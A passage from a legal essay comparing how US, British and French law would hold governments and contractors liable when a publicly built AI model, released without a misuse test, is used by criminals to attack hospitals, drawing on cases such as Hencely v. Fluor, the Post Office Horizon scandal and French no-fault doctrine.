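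Justice Brennan objected in dissent that approval might be "no more than a rubber stamp" from an official who never noticed the defect. He also warned that the defence would cover any made-to-order product, military or not, including space shuttles and mail trucks. Appeals courts have since disagreed about whether it covers civilian goods, so it is unclear whether a company that builds a scientific model for a civilian department could use the defence.

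### Breaking the government's instructions

On Veterans Day 2016, a Taliban operative named Ahmad Nayeb set off a suicide vest at Bagram Airfield, then the largest US base in Afghanistan, killing five people and wounding 17. Nayeb worked for a subcontractor of Fluor, which provided services on the base under a contract requiring it to hire Afghans wherever possible. The military had screened and approved him, although it knew of his past involvement with the Taliban. Its rules required Fluor to escort him everywhere except at his work site and to keep him in constant view, but he moved around the base unnoticed for nearly an hour after his shift. He had also checked out tools he did not need for his job and used them to build the bomb. An Army investigation found Fluor primarily responsible.

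Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier who confronted Nayeb, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries. He sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law. The lower courts threw out the case, reasoning that the government's immunity for combat activities also shields contractors working under military command, even if they disobey orders.

The Supreme Court reversed 6–3 in April 2026. In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), Justice Thomas wrote that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed it to do the very thing the victim is suing over. The government had required Fluor to hire Afghans, but it had neither ordered nor authorized Fluor to leave Nayeb unsupervised. Thomas compared the contract to the one for the air conditioner. Fluor could have obeyed both the military and South Carolina's negligence law, so the two did not conflict.

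Justice Alito, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh, argued in dissent that the Constitution gives war powers to the federal government alone and that state tort law cannot interfere with them. He expected Fluor to blame the military for letting Nayeb onto the base. A jury might then have to judge a wartime policy that accepted some risk in return for Afghan support, and lawyers might demand secret documents and question commanders. He also warned that contractors would weigh orders against what a jury might think years later.

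Alito's worry about evidence applies with some force to AI that companies build for the armed forces, since its safety tests and failures are likely to be secret. The majority answers that Congress can protect contractors if it wants to, as it did for companies that carried out atomic weapons tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) lists Congress's options, including overruling *Hencely* by statute and limiting protection to contractors that followed specific commands.

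### The hospital example with a contractor

Suppose a company builds the model in the hospital example for the department, and a federal official tells it in writing to release the weights without the misuse test. The families sue the company for releasing an untested model. *Yearsley* fits this case well, because the company did what the government asked. If the official had the power to drop the test, the discretionary function exception would probably protect the government too, leaving the families with no compensation.

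They could reply that the official only set a release date, and that a company able to meet it by putting more staff on testing was free to be careful, like the maker of the air conditioner. They could also reply that the official had no power to waive the test. The Court in *Hencely* recalled the case of Captain Little, who seized a Danish ship on the orders of the Navy Secretary. In 1804 the Court made him pay the owner, because the orders went beyond what Congress had allowed. By the same logic, an unlawful waiver would not protect the company. If a binding rule required the test, the waiver would also expose the government to suit under the Act.

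Now suppose the company dropped the test on its own. If the contract required the test, *Hencely* rules out a defence based on the government's authority. The defence probably also fails if the contract had no instruction on misuse testing, since *Boyle* does not protect a manufacturer on a point the government left open. The families still have to prove carelessness and causation. The government would probably escape liability for failing to notice, as it did in *Varig*.

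| Who dropped the test | Claim against the company | Claim against the government |
|---|---|---|
| An official with the power to drop it | Probably fails | Probably fails |
| An official who broke a binding rule | Can probably go ahead | Can probably go ahead |
| The company, with no instruction either way | Can go ahead | Probably fails |
| The company, in breach of its contract | Can go ahead | Probably fails |

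A case is hardest to classify when the company writes a test plan that omits the misuse test and the department approves it. The company would argue that the department authorized the plan by approving it. The families would cite the trial judge's finding in *GEO Group* that GEO had developed its work rules independently and that its contract did not require them.

*Boyle* is a poor fit for a language model even if it covers civilian products. The government can specify the model's size, its training data and the scores it must reach, but nobody can specify how a trillion-parameter model will respond to a criminal's instructions. Arcee AI also says that Genesis-Science-1 builds on the next generation of its Trinity models. If the dangerous ability came from Trinity, Genesis-Science-1 would be more like the stock helicopter than the custom one.

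The warning condition also has a gap, because it requires a supplier to disclose only the dangers it knows about, and a company that has not tested for misuse knows of fewer. The Court in *Boyle* rejected a version that would have put more pressure on contractors to identify defects, because it might discourage them from helping with design.

If the company loses, it may have to pay for the government's mistakes as well as its own. Alito noted that under South Carolina law, Fluor could owe all of Hencely's compensatory damages even if the military was partly to blame, because nobody can collect the military's share. In some other states, plaintiffs would not recover that share at all.

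### Promises to cover a contractor's losses

The government may still end up paying a judgment against a contractor. In Captain Little's time, Congress often passed private bills to repay officers who had lost such cases. The modern equivalent is an indemnity, a promise in advance to cover someone else's liability.

Federal officials generally cannot make open-ended promises of money that Congress has not appropriated. One exception is Public Law 85-804, a 1958 statute that lets the Defense Department and certain other agencies indemnify contractors against risks that the contract defines as unusually hazardous or nuclear. An agency could try to classify the release of a powerful AI model as such a risk. Contractors have also asked Congress for wider protection. Brennan's dissent in *Boyle* lists four indemnity bills from between 1979 and 1987, none of which passed.

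Laboratory operators have more generous terms. Under its standard contract, the Department of Energy reimburses them for most claims by outsiders, including legal costs, unless their managers caused the loss through willful misconduct, bad faith or a failure to use prudent business judgment. In the hospital example, the department could invoke the last exclusion by arguing that no prudent manager would have skipped the test. Arcee is not a laboratory operator, and its announcement of Genesis-Science-1 does not mention an indemnity.

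An indemnity usually helps victims because it gives them a defendant that can pay. It also weakens deterrence because, in Shavell's terms, a company with a full indemnity no longer bears any of the expected harm. A company that instead charges the government a higher price, as the Court in *Boyle* expected contractors to do, still gains by preventing accidents, because it receives the extra money whether or not one happens.

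An indemnity does not remove a contractor's immunity from suit. In *Regents of the University of California v. Doe* (1997), a man sued the university over a job at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The Supreme Court held that the university kept its immunity as an arm of the state, even though the Department of Energy had agreed to cover any judgment.

### Proposals for a public stake

In 2026, politicians of both parties proposed that the government take part ownership of AI companies. On June 5, President Trump said that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, making the public partners in an AI "revolution". *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) attributes the idea partly to growing hostility to AI among Trump's supporters. *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (Tech Times, 2026) describes a proposed public fund that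 OpenAI would donate shares to and that Anthropic was staying out of.

Senator Bernie Sanders went much further with a bill that would give the public half of the largest American AI companies. The resulting fund might hold about $7 trillion and pay everyone in the country about $1,000 in its first year (McNeal, *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, 2026). Some of the money would go to housing and other public needs (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). According to 杨's *美参议员桑德斯*, a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting, the bill would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, payable in voting shares, on AI companies with at least $200 million in annual revenue. It would also give the government equal representation on each company's board and the power to block decisions that harm the public. Sanders argues that a few of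 the richest people in the world should not control the technology.

Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the plan would give the government both control of the companies and a reason to keep them from failing. The same objection applies to liability, because a government that owns half of a company loses money when a victim wins a large judgment against the company, and it also writes the liability rules. Supporters can reply that a public veto might stop a dangerous release before anyone gets hurt, which a lawsuit cannot do.

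Smaller stakes have more support from the industry. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, describes a Financial Times report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested that leading AI companies each give the government a 5 percent stake. Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic and the administration denied having discussed a stake in Anthropic. In an interview published on October 1, Trump ruled out nationalizing the leading laboratories but said he "might" take shares in them, as the government had done with 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel.

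### When a company counts as a federal agency

The Act's definition of a federal agency, in the U.S. Code's *§ 2671. Definitions*, includes "corporations primarily acting as instrumentalities or agencies of the United States". Victims of negligence by such a corporation's employees have to sue the United States instead of the corporation under the Act.

Courts decide whether an organization is a federal agency mainly by how much control the government has over it. In *United States v. Orleans* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a local anti-poverty organization was not a federal agency, although it ran on federal money and had to follow federal rules, because the government did not supervise its daily work. In *Lewis v. United States* (1982), after a vehicle owned by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco injured a man, an appeals court held that the bank was not a federal agency either,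 because private banks owned its stock and it ran its own daily affairs.

A 5 or 10 percent government stake would therefore change nothing for the hospital's patients. The effect of the Sanders bill is less clear. Half the votes and a veto give the government a lot of power, but a company whose own managers still chose the tests and release dates would probably remain an ordinary defendant. The company would have a reason to argue otherwise, since winning would let it avoid a jury trial and punitive damages.

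The law treats a full takeover differently. Suppose the government buys every share of the company in the hospital example, puts the Department of Energy in charge of its daily operations, and keeps the same engineers. A manager then skips the test to meet a deadline. Before the takeover, a jury would have decided whether a reasonable developer would skip it. Afterward, a judge would first ask whether a binding federal rule required the test, and would probably dismiss the case if none did. A patient in Toronto, who could have sued the private company, would have no claim under the Act because the injury happened abroad.

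Congress could prevent this result when it authorized the takeover. It did so for the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, by excluding claims against it from the Act and letting people sue it directly. In *Thacker v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (2019), a man's fishing boat struck a power line that the authority's workers were raising from a river. The Supreme Court held that the discretionary function exception did not apply and that he could sue the authority much as he could a private power company. The Court left open a narrow immunity for activities that are governmental and not commercial. A nationalized AI company could claim this immunity for models built for the armed forces or intelligence agencies, but would have a weaker argument for a model it sold to hospitals.

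## Crown liability in the United Kingdom and the Post Office Horizon software

The United Kingdom has no discretionary function exception. Since 1948 people have been able to sue the Crown, the legal name for the central government, for its employees' torts, much as they could sue a private employer. The patients in the hospital example would therefore get into a British court fairly easily. They would then have to show that the government owed them a duty of care and prove what went wrong in a computer system that the government built. The Post Office's Horizon scandal shows how hard it can be to prove what went wrong in a computer system, even when the defendant has no immunity.

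### What the 1947 Act changed

The maxim "the King can do no wrong" once meant that nobody could sue the Crown without its permission, and that nobody could sue it in tort at all, because the law did not treat an official's wrong as the Crown's. Someone hit by an army truck could sue only the driver. Departments softened the rule by naming an official for the victim to sue and then paying the damages. That practice broke down after *Adams v. Naylor* (1946), in which an army minefield explosion had killed one boy and injured another. The House of Lords, then the highest court, insisted that the named officer was liable only for his own fault.

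The *Crown Proceedings Act 1947* made the Crown liable in tort as if it were "a private person of full age and capacity". It covers torts by the Crown's servants and agents, breaches of an employer's duties to staff, and dangerous property. The Crown is liable for an employee's tort only if the victim could have sued the employee personally. Unlike American officials, British officials also remain personally liable, though their departments normally pay.

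The Act left the Crown with some privileges. In ordinary civil proceedings, a court cannot issue an injunction (an order to do or stop doing something) against the Crown, but can declare the claimant's rights instead. However, the House of Lords held in *M v. Home Office* (1993) that courts can issue injunctions against ministers in judicial review, the separate procedure for challenging the lawfulness of official decisions. A winning claimant also cannot seize Crown property. Instead, the court issues a certificate stating the sum owed, and the department has a legal duty to pay it.

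The Act also preserves the Crown's powers to defend the country and train its forces, including those under the royal prerogative, which ministers hold without a statute. If a case depends on whether officials used the prerogative properly, a minister can certify that their actions were necessary for defence, and the court must accept the certificate on that point. A developer working for the Ministry of Defence could therefore have protection that a civilian department lacks. A separate law, the State Immunity Act 1978, covers foreign governments.

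### Making things worse and failing to protect

A claimant can sue the Crown as if it were a private person, but this helps only if a private person would be liable. English law seldom holds anyone liable for failing to protect a stranger, and courts apply the same rule to public bodies, even those whose job is to protect people.

In *Robinson v. Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2018), officers tried to arrest a suspected drug dealer on a busy street in Huddersfield. He struggled, and he and the officers knocked over Elizabeth Robinson, a frail 76-year-old who was walking past. The Supreme Court held the police liable because they had no special immunity and had started the arrest that injured her, rather than merely failing to protect her. The suspect's resistance was part of the cause, but the police were still liable because the officers should have foreseen it.

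The Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Tindall v. Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024). A driver who had skidded on black ice called the police to warn them about the road. Officers put up a warning sign while they cleared the debris, then removed it and left with the ice still there. Soon afterward another car skidded into Malcolm Tindall's, and both drivers died. The Court held that the police owed Tindall no duty because they had left the road no more dangerous than they had found it. It accepted that someone who knowingly discourages others from helping can be liable for making matters worse. The first driver had been trying to warn traffic before the police arrived, but there was no evidence that the officers knew or should have known this.

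Releasing an unsafe model looks more like *Robinson*, because the public body trained and published the model, and the criminals would not otherwise have had it. Skipping the test is an omission, but so is a driver's failure to brake, and no court would excuse the driver on that ground.

The government would answer that criminals attacked the hospital, and that English law rarely makes one person pay for another's crime. In *Smith v. Littlewoods* (1987), vandals set fire to an empty cinema and the fire damaged nearby buildings. The House of Lords held that the owner was not liable because it had no reason to expect a fire. The families' best reply is *Home Office v. Dorset Yacht Co.* (1970), in which young offenders escaped from a training camp on an island while their supervisors slept, then damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the Home Office, a government department, could owe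 the yacht's owner a duty because its officers controlled the boys and could foresee what they would do. A developer doesn't control criminals, but until release it controls whether they get the model. It would also struggle to argue that it had no reason to expect an attack, because the test it skipped was meant to detect this kind of misuse.

A government body that only tests other developers' models is closer to the police in *Tindall*. If the UK's AI Security Institute examined a company's model and missed a dangerous ability, it would probably not be liable to the hospital's patients. They might have a claim if the company dropped its own tests because it was relying on the institute, and the institute knew this.

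The fullest guidance on AI is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement published in July 2026 by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the Ministry of Justice. In it, Lavy, Munden and colleagues argue that existing law can handle most claims. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports their view that developers of foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which others build products, are unlikely to owe a duty over uses that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested. This would not necessarily defeat the families' claim, because they complain that the developer itself left out a test for a foreseeable use. The statement does not bind courts and covers only unintended harm. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes that it also leaves out issues arising from public authorities' use of AI.

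### Product liability and downloaded software

Under product liability, the families would not have to prove carelessness. Part I of the *Consumer Protection Act 1987* makes a producer liable for deaths and injuries caused by a defect in its product. It binds the Crown only as far as the *Crown Proceedings Act 1947* makes the Crown liable in tort. Britain therefore allows the kind of no-fault claim against the central government that *Laird v. Nelms* rules out in the United States.

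The main problem is that the Act defines a product as "any goods or electricity". In *St Albans v. ICL* (1996), a judge in the Court of Appeal said that a disk carrying a program is goods but the program alone is not. On that view, nobody could bring a product claim over model weights that criminals had downloaded. The Act also covers property damage only where the property is for private use, so the hospital could not claim for its repairs. A producer is also not liable if scientific knowledge at the time would not have let producers of such a product discover the defect. A developer could rely on that defence if it had run every known test, but hardly if it had skipped a standard one.

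The Law Commission, the official body that recommends law reform in England and Wales, is reviewing these rules. Its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) calls the 1987 Act "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. Its *Product liability* sets out provisional proposals, open for comment from October 8, 2026 to January 14, 2027. The proposals would count software and AI systems as products and treat a download as a way of supplying them. They would also compensate people for destroyed data and let courts presume a defect when proving one is exceptionally difficult, leaving the producer to show otherwise. The final report is due in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to pass any changes. Northern Ireland is due to adopt the EU's new product rules sooner, by December 9, 2026, according to CMS's *Product Liability reform*.

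### Horizon

The Post Office was a government department until 1969, and the 1947 Act originally gave it special protection against claims over lost mail. It later became a company, and *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) describes the government as its single shareholder. The company has no Crown immunity, so its victims could always sue it.

In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the Japanese company Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed subpostmasters run most branches, and the Post Office held them responsible for missing money. Faults in Horizon created false shortfalls, which many subpostmasters covered from their savings. Courts wrongly convicted hundreds of others of crimes such as theft and false accounting between 1999 and 2015. The Post Office brought most of these cases itself, using the right of private prosecution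 that anyone has in England and Wales. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that the Department for Work and Pensions prosecuted about 100 more for benefit fraud, with the Post Office's support. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, was pregnant when a judge sent her to prison in 2010 over a shortfall of £74,000.

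The Post Office also won in the civil courts. It sued Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Yorkshire, for a shortfall of about £25,000. Castleton, who could not afford a lawyer, argued that the computer was wrong. The judge required him to disprove the branch accounts because he had signed them, and ruled in 2007 that Horizon had worked properly. Castleton had to pay the Post Office's legal costs of £321,000 and went bankrupt.

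Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster in Wales, eventually organized a group of 555 claimants to share the expense of a lawsuit. In *Bates v. Post Office* (2019), Mr Justice Fraser ruled that Horizon contained bugs that could cause false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had long denied. To prove these facts, the claimants had to get the system's error records from their opponents.

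The two sides settled that December for £57.75 million. Lawyers and the investors who had funded the case took about £46 million, which left the claimants roughly £20,000 each, though many had lost far more. Nearly four pounds went to lawyers and investors for each pound that reached a victim, a far worse ratio than the one Shavell cites.

The judgment helped the victims more than the money did. In 2021 the Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions, including Misra's, because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon. But other appeals went slowly. In January 2024 the television network ITV broadcast a drama about Bates, and within about a week the government promised to overturn the remaining convictions by law. The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024 overturned them that May, although it did not cover cases brought by the Department for Work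 and Pensions.

Government redress has since far exceeded what the lawsuit obtained. By July 31, 2026, public schemes had paid about £1,666 million to more than 13,300 people, according to *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026*. The Horizon Shortfall Scheme paid the largest share, £1,026 million, mostly to people whom the Post Office had not prosecuted. The current scheme for people with overturned convictions paid £319 million. The scheme for the 492 members of the Bates group who had no convictions paid £235 million, about four times the 2019 settlement. Of the original 555 claimants, 63 still had no final settlement. Taxpayers bear most of this cost. In June 2026, a committee of MPs was still urging Fujitsu to make an interim payment, according to Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*.

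A public inquiry that began in 2020 has heard 298 witnesses, according to the law firm Hodge Jones & Allen in *Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry’s Report*. The first volume of the inquiry's final report, published in July 2025, concluded that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal. It also found that Post Office managers should have known that Horizon was faulty but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", as Payne (2025) reports in *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*. In July 2026 the inquiry's chair, Williams (2026), wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that the other five volumes, which cover who did what and when, were still some months away. Police said at the end of November that their investigation had focused on 15 suspects, according to headlines from the BBC and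 others listed on NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*.

Horizon gives little reason to think that lawsuits make state bodies careful. The Post Office could be sued throughout, yet it kept prosecuting people for some 15 years. Its victims were scattered and poor, and each thought they were the only one. But without the victims' lawsuit, there might have been no judgment for the appeals, the drama or the new law to build on. Unlike in Robodebt, the Australian scheme that used automated calculations to demand welfare debts people did not owe, a company stood between the government and the victims, so for years ministers could treat the scandal as the Post Office's business.

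### The presumption that computers work

The law of evidence also worked against Horizon's victims, because English courts presume in criminal trials that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. From 1984, prosecutors had to show that a computer was working properly before they could use its records, but Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, the year Horizon reached the branches.

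A defendant can rebut the presumption, as Mason (2025) notes in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, but whoever runs the system usually holds the evidence needed to do so. Subpostmasters could see that the figures were wrong but had no way to find out why. In *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the rule. Probable Futures, an academic research project, responded that the presumption was outdated now that police and courts use AI systems with probabilistic outputs. As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have announced a decision.

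The presumption that a computer was working correctly fits AI badly because it assumes a clear line between working and broken. Horizon was meant to add up money, so a wrong total was a fault. A language model can run exactly as its developer built it and still give a nurse the wrong dose. Proof that the computer worked correctly would then show almost nothing about whether the model was safe, but a judge used to ordinary software might take it as evidence of safety.

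The victim in a civil claim over AI must prove the case anyway, so access to records matters more than the presumption that computers work correctly. A department that ran its model as an online service would hold the logs, test results and engineers' messages, as the Post Office and Fujitsu held Horizon's error records. English courts can order a party to disclose relevant documents, but the Horizon litigation showed that a determined opponent can resist for a long time and that the documents can be expensive to understand.

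### The hospital example in Britain

Suppose a civilian government department trains the model, skips the test and releases the weights, and the hospital is in Leeds. The families can sue the department as of right. They don't need to find a binding rule that required the test, which gives them a large advantage over American claimants. A court would still be reluctant to second-guess how much the department spent on testing, but it would consider the spending mainly as part of deciding what was reasonable. A plan that the department's own staff wrote and then ignored would be good evidence against the department.

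The families then have to prove causation without usage logs, as in the United States. English courts usually require proof that the harm would not have happened without the breach, and relax this rule mainly in cases about asbestos-related and similar diseases. The families may find it easier to sue the hospital if its security was poor. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) reports the Taskforce's view that a hospital trust cannot escape liability for a faulty AI diagnostic tool by blaming the developer. A trust that had neglected its own security would similarly struggle to escape liability by blaming the criminals.

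A patient in Toronto would also have a better chance of successfully suing the British government than the American one. The 1947 Act does not bar claims over injuries abroad, and Iraqi civilians have sued the Ministry of Defence in London over their treatment by British troops. The court would probably apply the law of Ontario, where the injury happened.

If the families win, the department pays from public funds. The lack of injunctions makes little difference once the weights have been released. Before release, someone who learned about the skipped test could seek judicial review, but outsiders rarely know which tests a department has skipped.

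A wholly state-owned company that built the model would probably not be part of the Crown. In *Tamlin v. Hannaford* (1950), the Court of Appeal held that the body running Britain's nationalized railways was not part of the Crown, even though a minister appointed its members and could give it directions. If so, the families could sue the company like any private firm and seize its property if it did not pay, and a court could order it to stop distributing the weights.

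The company may be unable to pay the damages. The government, like any shareholder, does not owe its company's debts, so a £500 million judgment against a company with £50 million in assets could leave the victims with a tenth of their money unless ministers chose to help. The families could also try to sue the department that owned the company. In *Vedanta v. Lungowe* (2019), Zambian villagers sued a British mining group over pollution from its subsidiary's copper mine, and the Supreme Court let the case proceed because the parent had arguably helped run the mine. The families could make a similar argument if a minister had pressed the company to release the model by a certain date. Their case would be weaker if the minister had asked no questions about testing.

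## French no-fault liability for dangerous public activities

French courts can order the state to pay for harm even when nobody was careless. Since 1919 they have done so when a public body exposed people to an unusually serious risk, and in one group of cases the state had to pay for crimes that other people committed. French law is therefore closer than American or British law to the no-fault rule that Weil and Porcaro propose for advanced AI. It is unclear whether the French rule would cover a published AI model, because French courts do not appear to have decided whether software can count as dangerous under it.

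### A separate law for the state

On November 3, 1871, Agnès Blanco, aged five, was walking past a state tobacco warehouse in Bordeaux when workers pushed a wagon out. The wagon knocked her down and ran over her thigh, and she lost the leg. Her father sued the workers and the state for 40,000 francs in the ordinary civil court. The prefect, the state's local representative, objected that this court had no power to hear the claim against the state. The dispute went to the Tribunal des conflits, which decides whether a case belongs in the ordinary courts or in the administrative courts that handle claims against public bodies.

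In *Blanco* (1873), the Tribunal held that the Civil Code, which governs relations between private people, does not govern the state's liability for harm caused by its employees. That liability is "neither general nor absolute" and has its own rules, which vary with the needs of each public service. Only the administrative courts can apply them. The US and British statutes instead base the government's liability on that of a private person.

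Separate rules for the state could easily have exempted it from liability. *Section III* (2020), a textbook chapter on French administrative law, explains that 19th-century judges still believed the sovereign could do no wrong, so they would not find the state at fault. But they could order it to pay compensation without finding fault, because that implied no wrongdoing, and they had been compensating people for property damage caused by public works since early in the century. Fault became the ordinary basis of state liability only in the early 20th century. Today a claimant usually has to prove simple carelessness, but for some activities, such as supervising banks, normally has to prove gross fault.

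### Grenades, police guns and escaped inmates

During the First World War, the French army kept a large stock of grenades in the Fort de la Double-Couronne, in a densely populated area. The fort exploded on March 4, 1916, and the war minister refused to compensate a local manufacturer for his losses. In *Regnault-Desroziers* (1919), the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, ruled for the manufacturer. It found that soldiers had constantly moved the grenades in makeshift conditions to supply the front, creating risks beyond those that neighbours normally have to accept. The state was therefore liable for an accident even without fault, unless an act of war had caused it.

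*Lecomte* (1949) extended this reasoning to police weapons. An officer in Paris fired while trying to stop a car reported to be carrying suspicious people, and killed a man who had not been careless. The police were normally liable only for gross fault, but the Conseil d'État held that the state was liable even without fault when officers used weapons that carried exceptional risks, if the harm exceeded the burdens people must normally bear in return for having a police force. The rule protects bystanders, but a person the police were targeting must still prove fault.

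In February 1952, two young offenders slipped away from a group walk at a supervised education centre in Aniane, in southern France, and burgled the nearby villa of a man named Thouzellier. The centre had alerted the police at once, and in *Thouzellier* (1956) the Conseil d'État found no fault but still held the state liable. The court reasoned that Parliament had replaced imprisonment with a more liberal method of rehabilitation, which created a special risk for people living near such centres, who had lost the protection of the old discipline. It later applied the same rule to psychiatric patients treated outside hospital and, in 1987, to prisoners on parole or temporary leave.

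The state has few defences to no-fault claims. In a fault claim, it can point to another person who contributed to the harm. But in a 2008 case about a minor in state custody, the Conseil d'État held that only the victim's own fault or *force majeure*, an overwhelming and unforeseeable event, could reduce or remove liability without fault. In *Thouzellier*, the burglars' crime did not excuse the state. In *Smith v. Littlewoods*, by contrast, the House of Lords excused the owner of a cinema that vandals burned, because the owner had no reason to expect a fire.

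### Equality before public burdens

French courts also award compensation without fault where the state has created no special risk. The principle is that citizens should share the burdens of public action equally, so if a lawful decision places an unusually heavy burden on a few people, the public should compensate them. The harm must be abnormal, meaning worse than the inconveniences everyone has to accept, and specific, meaning it falls on particular people rather than the public at large. For example, the state electricity company EDF had to compensate farmers after it built a four-hectare substation in the middle of their land.

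*Section III* also places under this heading people whose work for the state puts them in a dangerous situation. In 1962 the Conseil d'État awarded compensation to the French consul in Seoul after North Korean troops looted his belongings, because the government had left him exposed to exceptional risks.

The harm does not have to be abnormal and specific in every kind of case, although summaries of French law sometimes suggest that it does. The claimant always has to prove a causal link, but the other requirements depend on the ground:

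| Ground | Example | What the claimant must show |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous thing | Grenades stored beside homes | A risk beyond what neighbours normally accept |
| Police weapon | A bystander shot dead | An exceptional risk, and harm graver than people must normally bear |
| Dangerous method | A burglary by escaped inmates | A special risk to outsiders |
| Dangerous situation | A consul's looted belongings | An exceptional risk, normally with serious harm |
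| Equality before public burdens | A substation in the middle of a farm | Abnormal and specific harm |

### The hospital example in France

Suppose the public body in the hospital example is a French ministry and the hospital network is in Lyon. The families could bring an ordinary fault claim over the skipped test. In 2004 the Conseil d'État found the state at fault over asbestos because it had done no research into the risk to workers, though people had long known the dust was harmful. That is nearly the opposite of the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Dalehite* that officials could decide whether the fertilizer needed more experiments. But in a fault claim, the ministry could reduce what it owed by pointing to the criminals' part in the attack.

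To win without proving fault, the families could argue that the weights were a dangerous thing. They could compare the weights, which harm people only when somebody misuses them, to a gun, which does nothing until somebody fires it. The grenades were dangerous partly because of how the army kept them, and *Section III* concludes that neighbours of a properly run depot would have had to prove fault. The families would similarly argue that releasing an untested model creates more risk than publishing a model normally does.

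French courts, however, read these categories narrowly. According to teaching material from Université Paris 1, the Conseil d'État refused in 1956 and again in May 2024 to treat tear gas as a dangerous thing. If criminals could already download equally capable models, the ministry could argue that its own release added no exceptional risk.

*Thouzellier* may be a better fit. The government there chose a more open method for the public good and gave up safeguards that had protected outsiders. A ministry that publishes a model's weights for the sake of open science, when it could have run the model as an online service, similarly gives up its usage logs and its power to switch the model off. The comparison is weaker for a model that nobody would have kept closed. In *Société Maaf Assurances* (2012), the Conseil d'État refused to apply the rule to a minor attending a day hospital, a kind of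 patient doctors would not normally have confined.

The other difficulty with *Thouzellier* is that the burglars were in the state's charge, while the hospital's attackers are linked to the ministry only through the model. The jurist Maurice Hauriou's criticism of *Regnault-Desroziers*, which the *Revue générale du droit* republished as *Conditions et limites de la responsabilité pour risque* (2014), gives the families some help. He warned that the court's reasoning would make the state pay when criminals blew up a munitions depot, even if the army had done nothing wrong. Hauriou meant this as a reason to reject the principle, but if he read the ruling correctly, the state remains liable when a crime exploits a danger it created. The exception for acts of war could still protect the ministry if the attackers were working for an enemy state.

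The equality ground would suit the three deaths in Lyon, which are grave and affect only a few families. It would be much less useful after a larger disaster, such as criminals using the model to shut down hospitals across France, because the government could argue that the harm had fallen on the whole population and so was no longer specific. The dangerous-method cases do not require specific harm, and they cover damaged property as well as injuries, so the hospital could also claim the cost of its repairs.

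### Acts of government

French courts refuse to review a small class of decisions known as acts of government, most of which concern foreign relations or the government's dealings with Parliament. This bar is much narrower than the US discretionary function exception and would not cover a research ministry's ordinary decision to publish a model. But if the government shared the model's weights with an ally under a treaty, or released them as part of a diplomatic agreement, it could argue that the decision was inseparable from its foreign policy.

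Until recently that argument would probably have ended the case. In 2014 a French insurer asked the foreign ministry to take up its claim against Algeria at the International Court of Justice. The ministry did not respond, which counts as a refusal in French law. An appeal court treated the refusal as immune from any claim. In *Mutuelle centrale de réassurance* (2024), the Conseil d'État held that such a decision can make the state liable under the principle of equality before public burdens. CREAM (2024), a research centre at the University of Montpellier, stresses that the court excluded claims based on fault. The hospital's patients therefore could not base a claim on the skipped test and would have to show abnormal and specific harm.

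The state also remains immune from liability for damage caused by military operations, according to *Section III*. A model that injured civilians in combat would probably fall under that immunity, as it would in the United States.

### The Conseil d'État's study of public AI

The Conseil d'État also advises the government, and in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, it published *Intelligence artificielle et action publique*, a study commissioned by the prime minister. It expects fault to be the main basis for claims over public AI. Its standard is demanding where the state uses AI to deal with the public. An unlawful decision is always a fault, with or without AI, and so is wrong information from a chatbot, just as it would be from a clerk. The Conseil d'État thinks public bodies should bear the risk of machine learning's inevitable errors because that gives them a reason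 to choose reliable systems.

The study is less favorable to claimants on liability without fault. It relies on equality before public burdens and does not discuss exceptional risk, the ground for liability in cases from the grenades to the escaped inmates. Its example is a system that seriously disadvantages a small, well-defined group in a way that science cannot yet correct. A court might let the state keep using the system but order it to compensate the group. Because the conditions for such claims are strict, the Conseil d'État suggests that the government consider compensation funds for valuable systems with risks it cannot eliminate. It adds that judges may develop rules that make claims easier in some fields, as they did in 2003 for defective equipment in public hospitals.

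The study gives the hospital's patients little direct help because it concerns AI that public bodies use, and the patients never dealt with the ministry's model. It also warns that causation may be hard to prove when the system did not interact with the victim or when a human act came between them, and both were the case in the Lyon attack.

Since then, French litigation over public algorithms has often been about whether they are lawful. In October 2024, for example, 15 organisations challenged the scoring algorithm of the national family benefits agency before the Conseil d'État. Such a case can stop the use of a system, but it does not decide who must pay for an accident.

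### The case for and against copying the French rule

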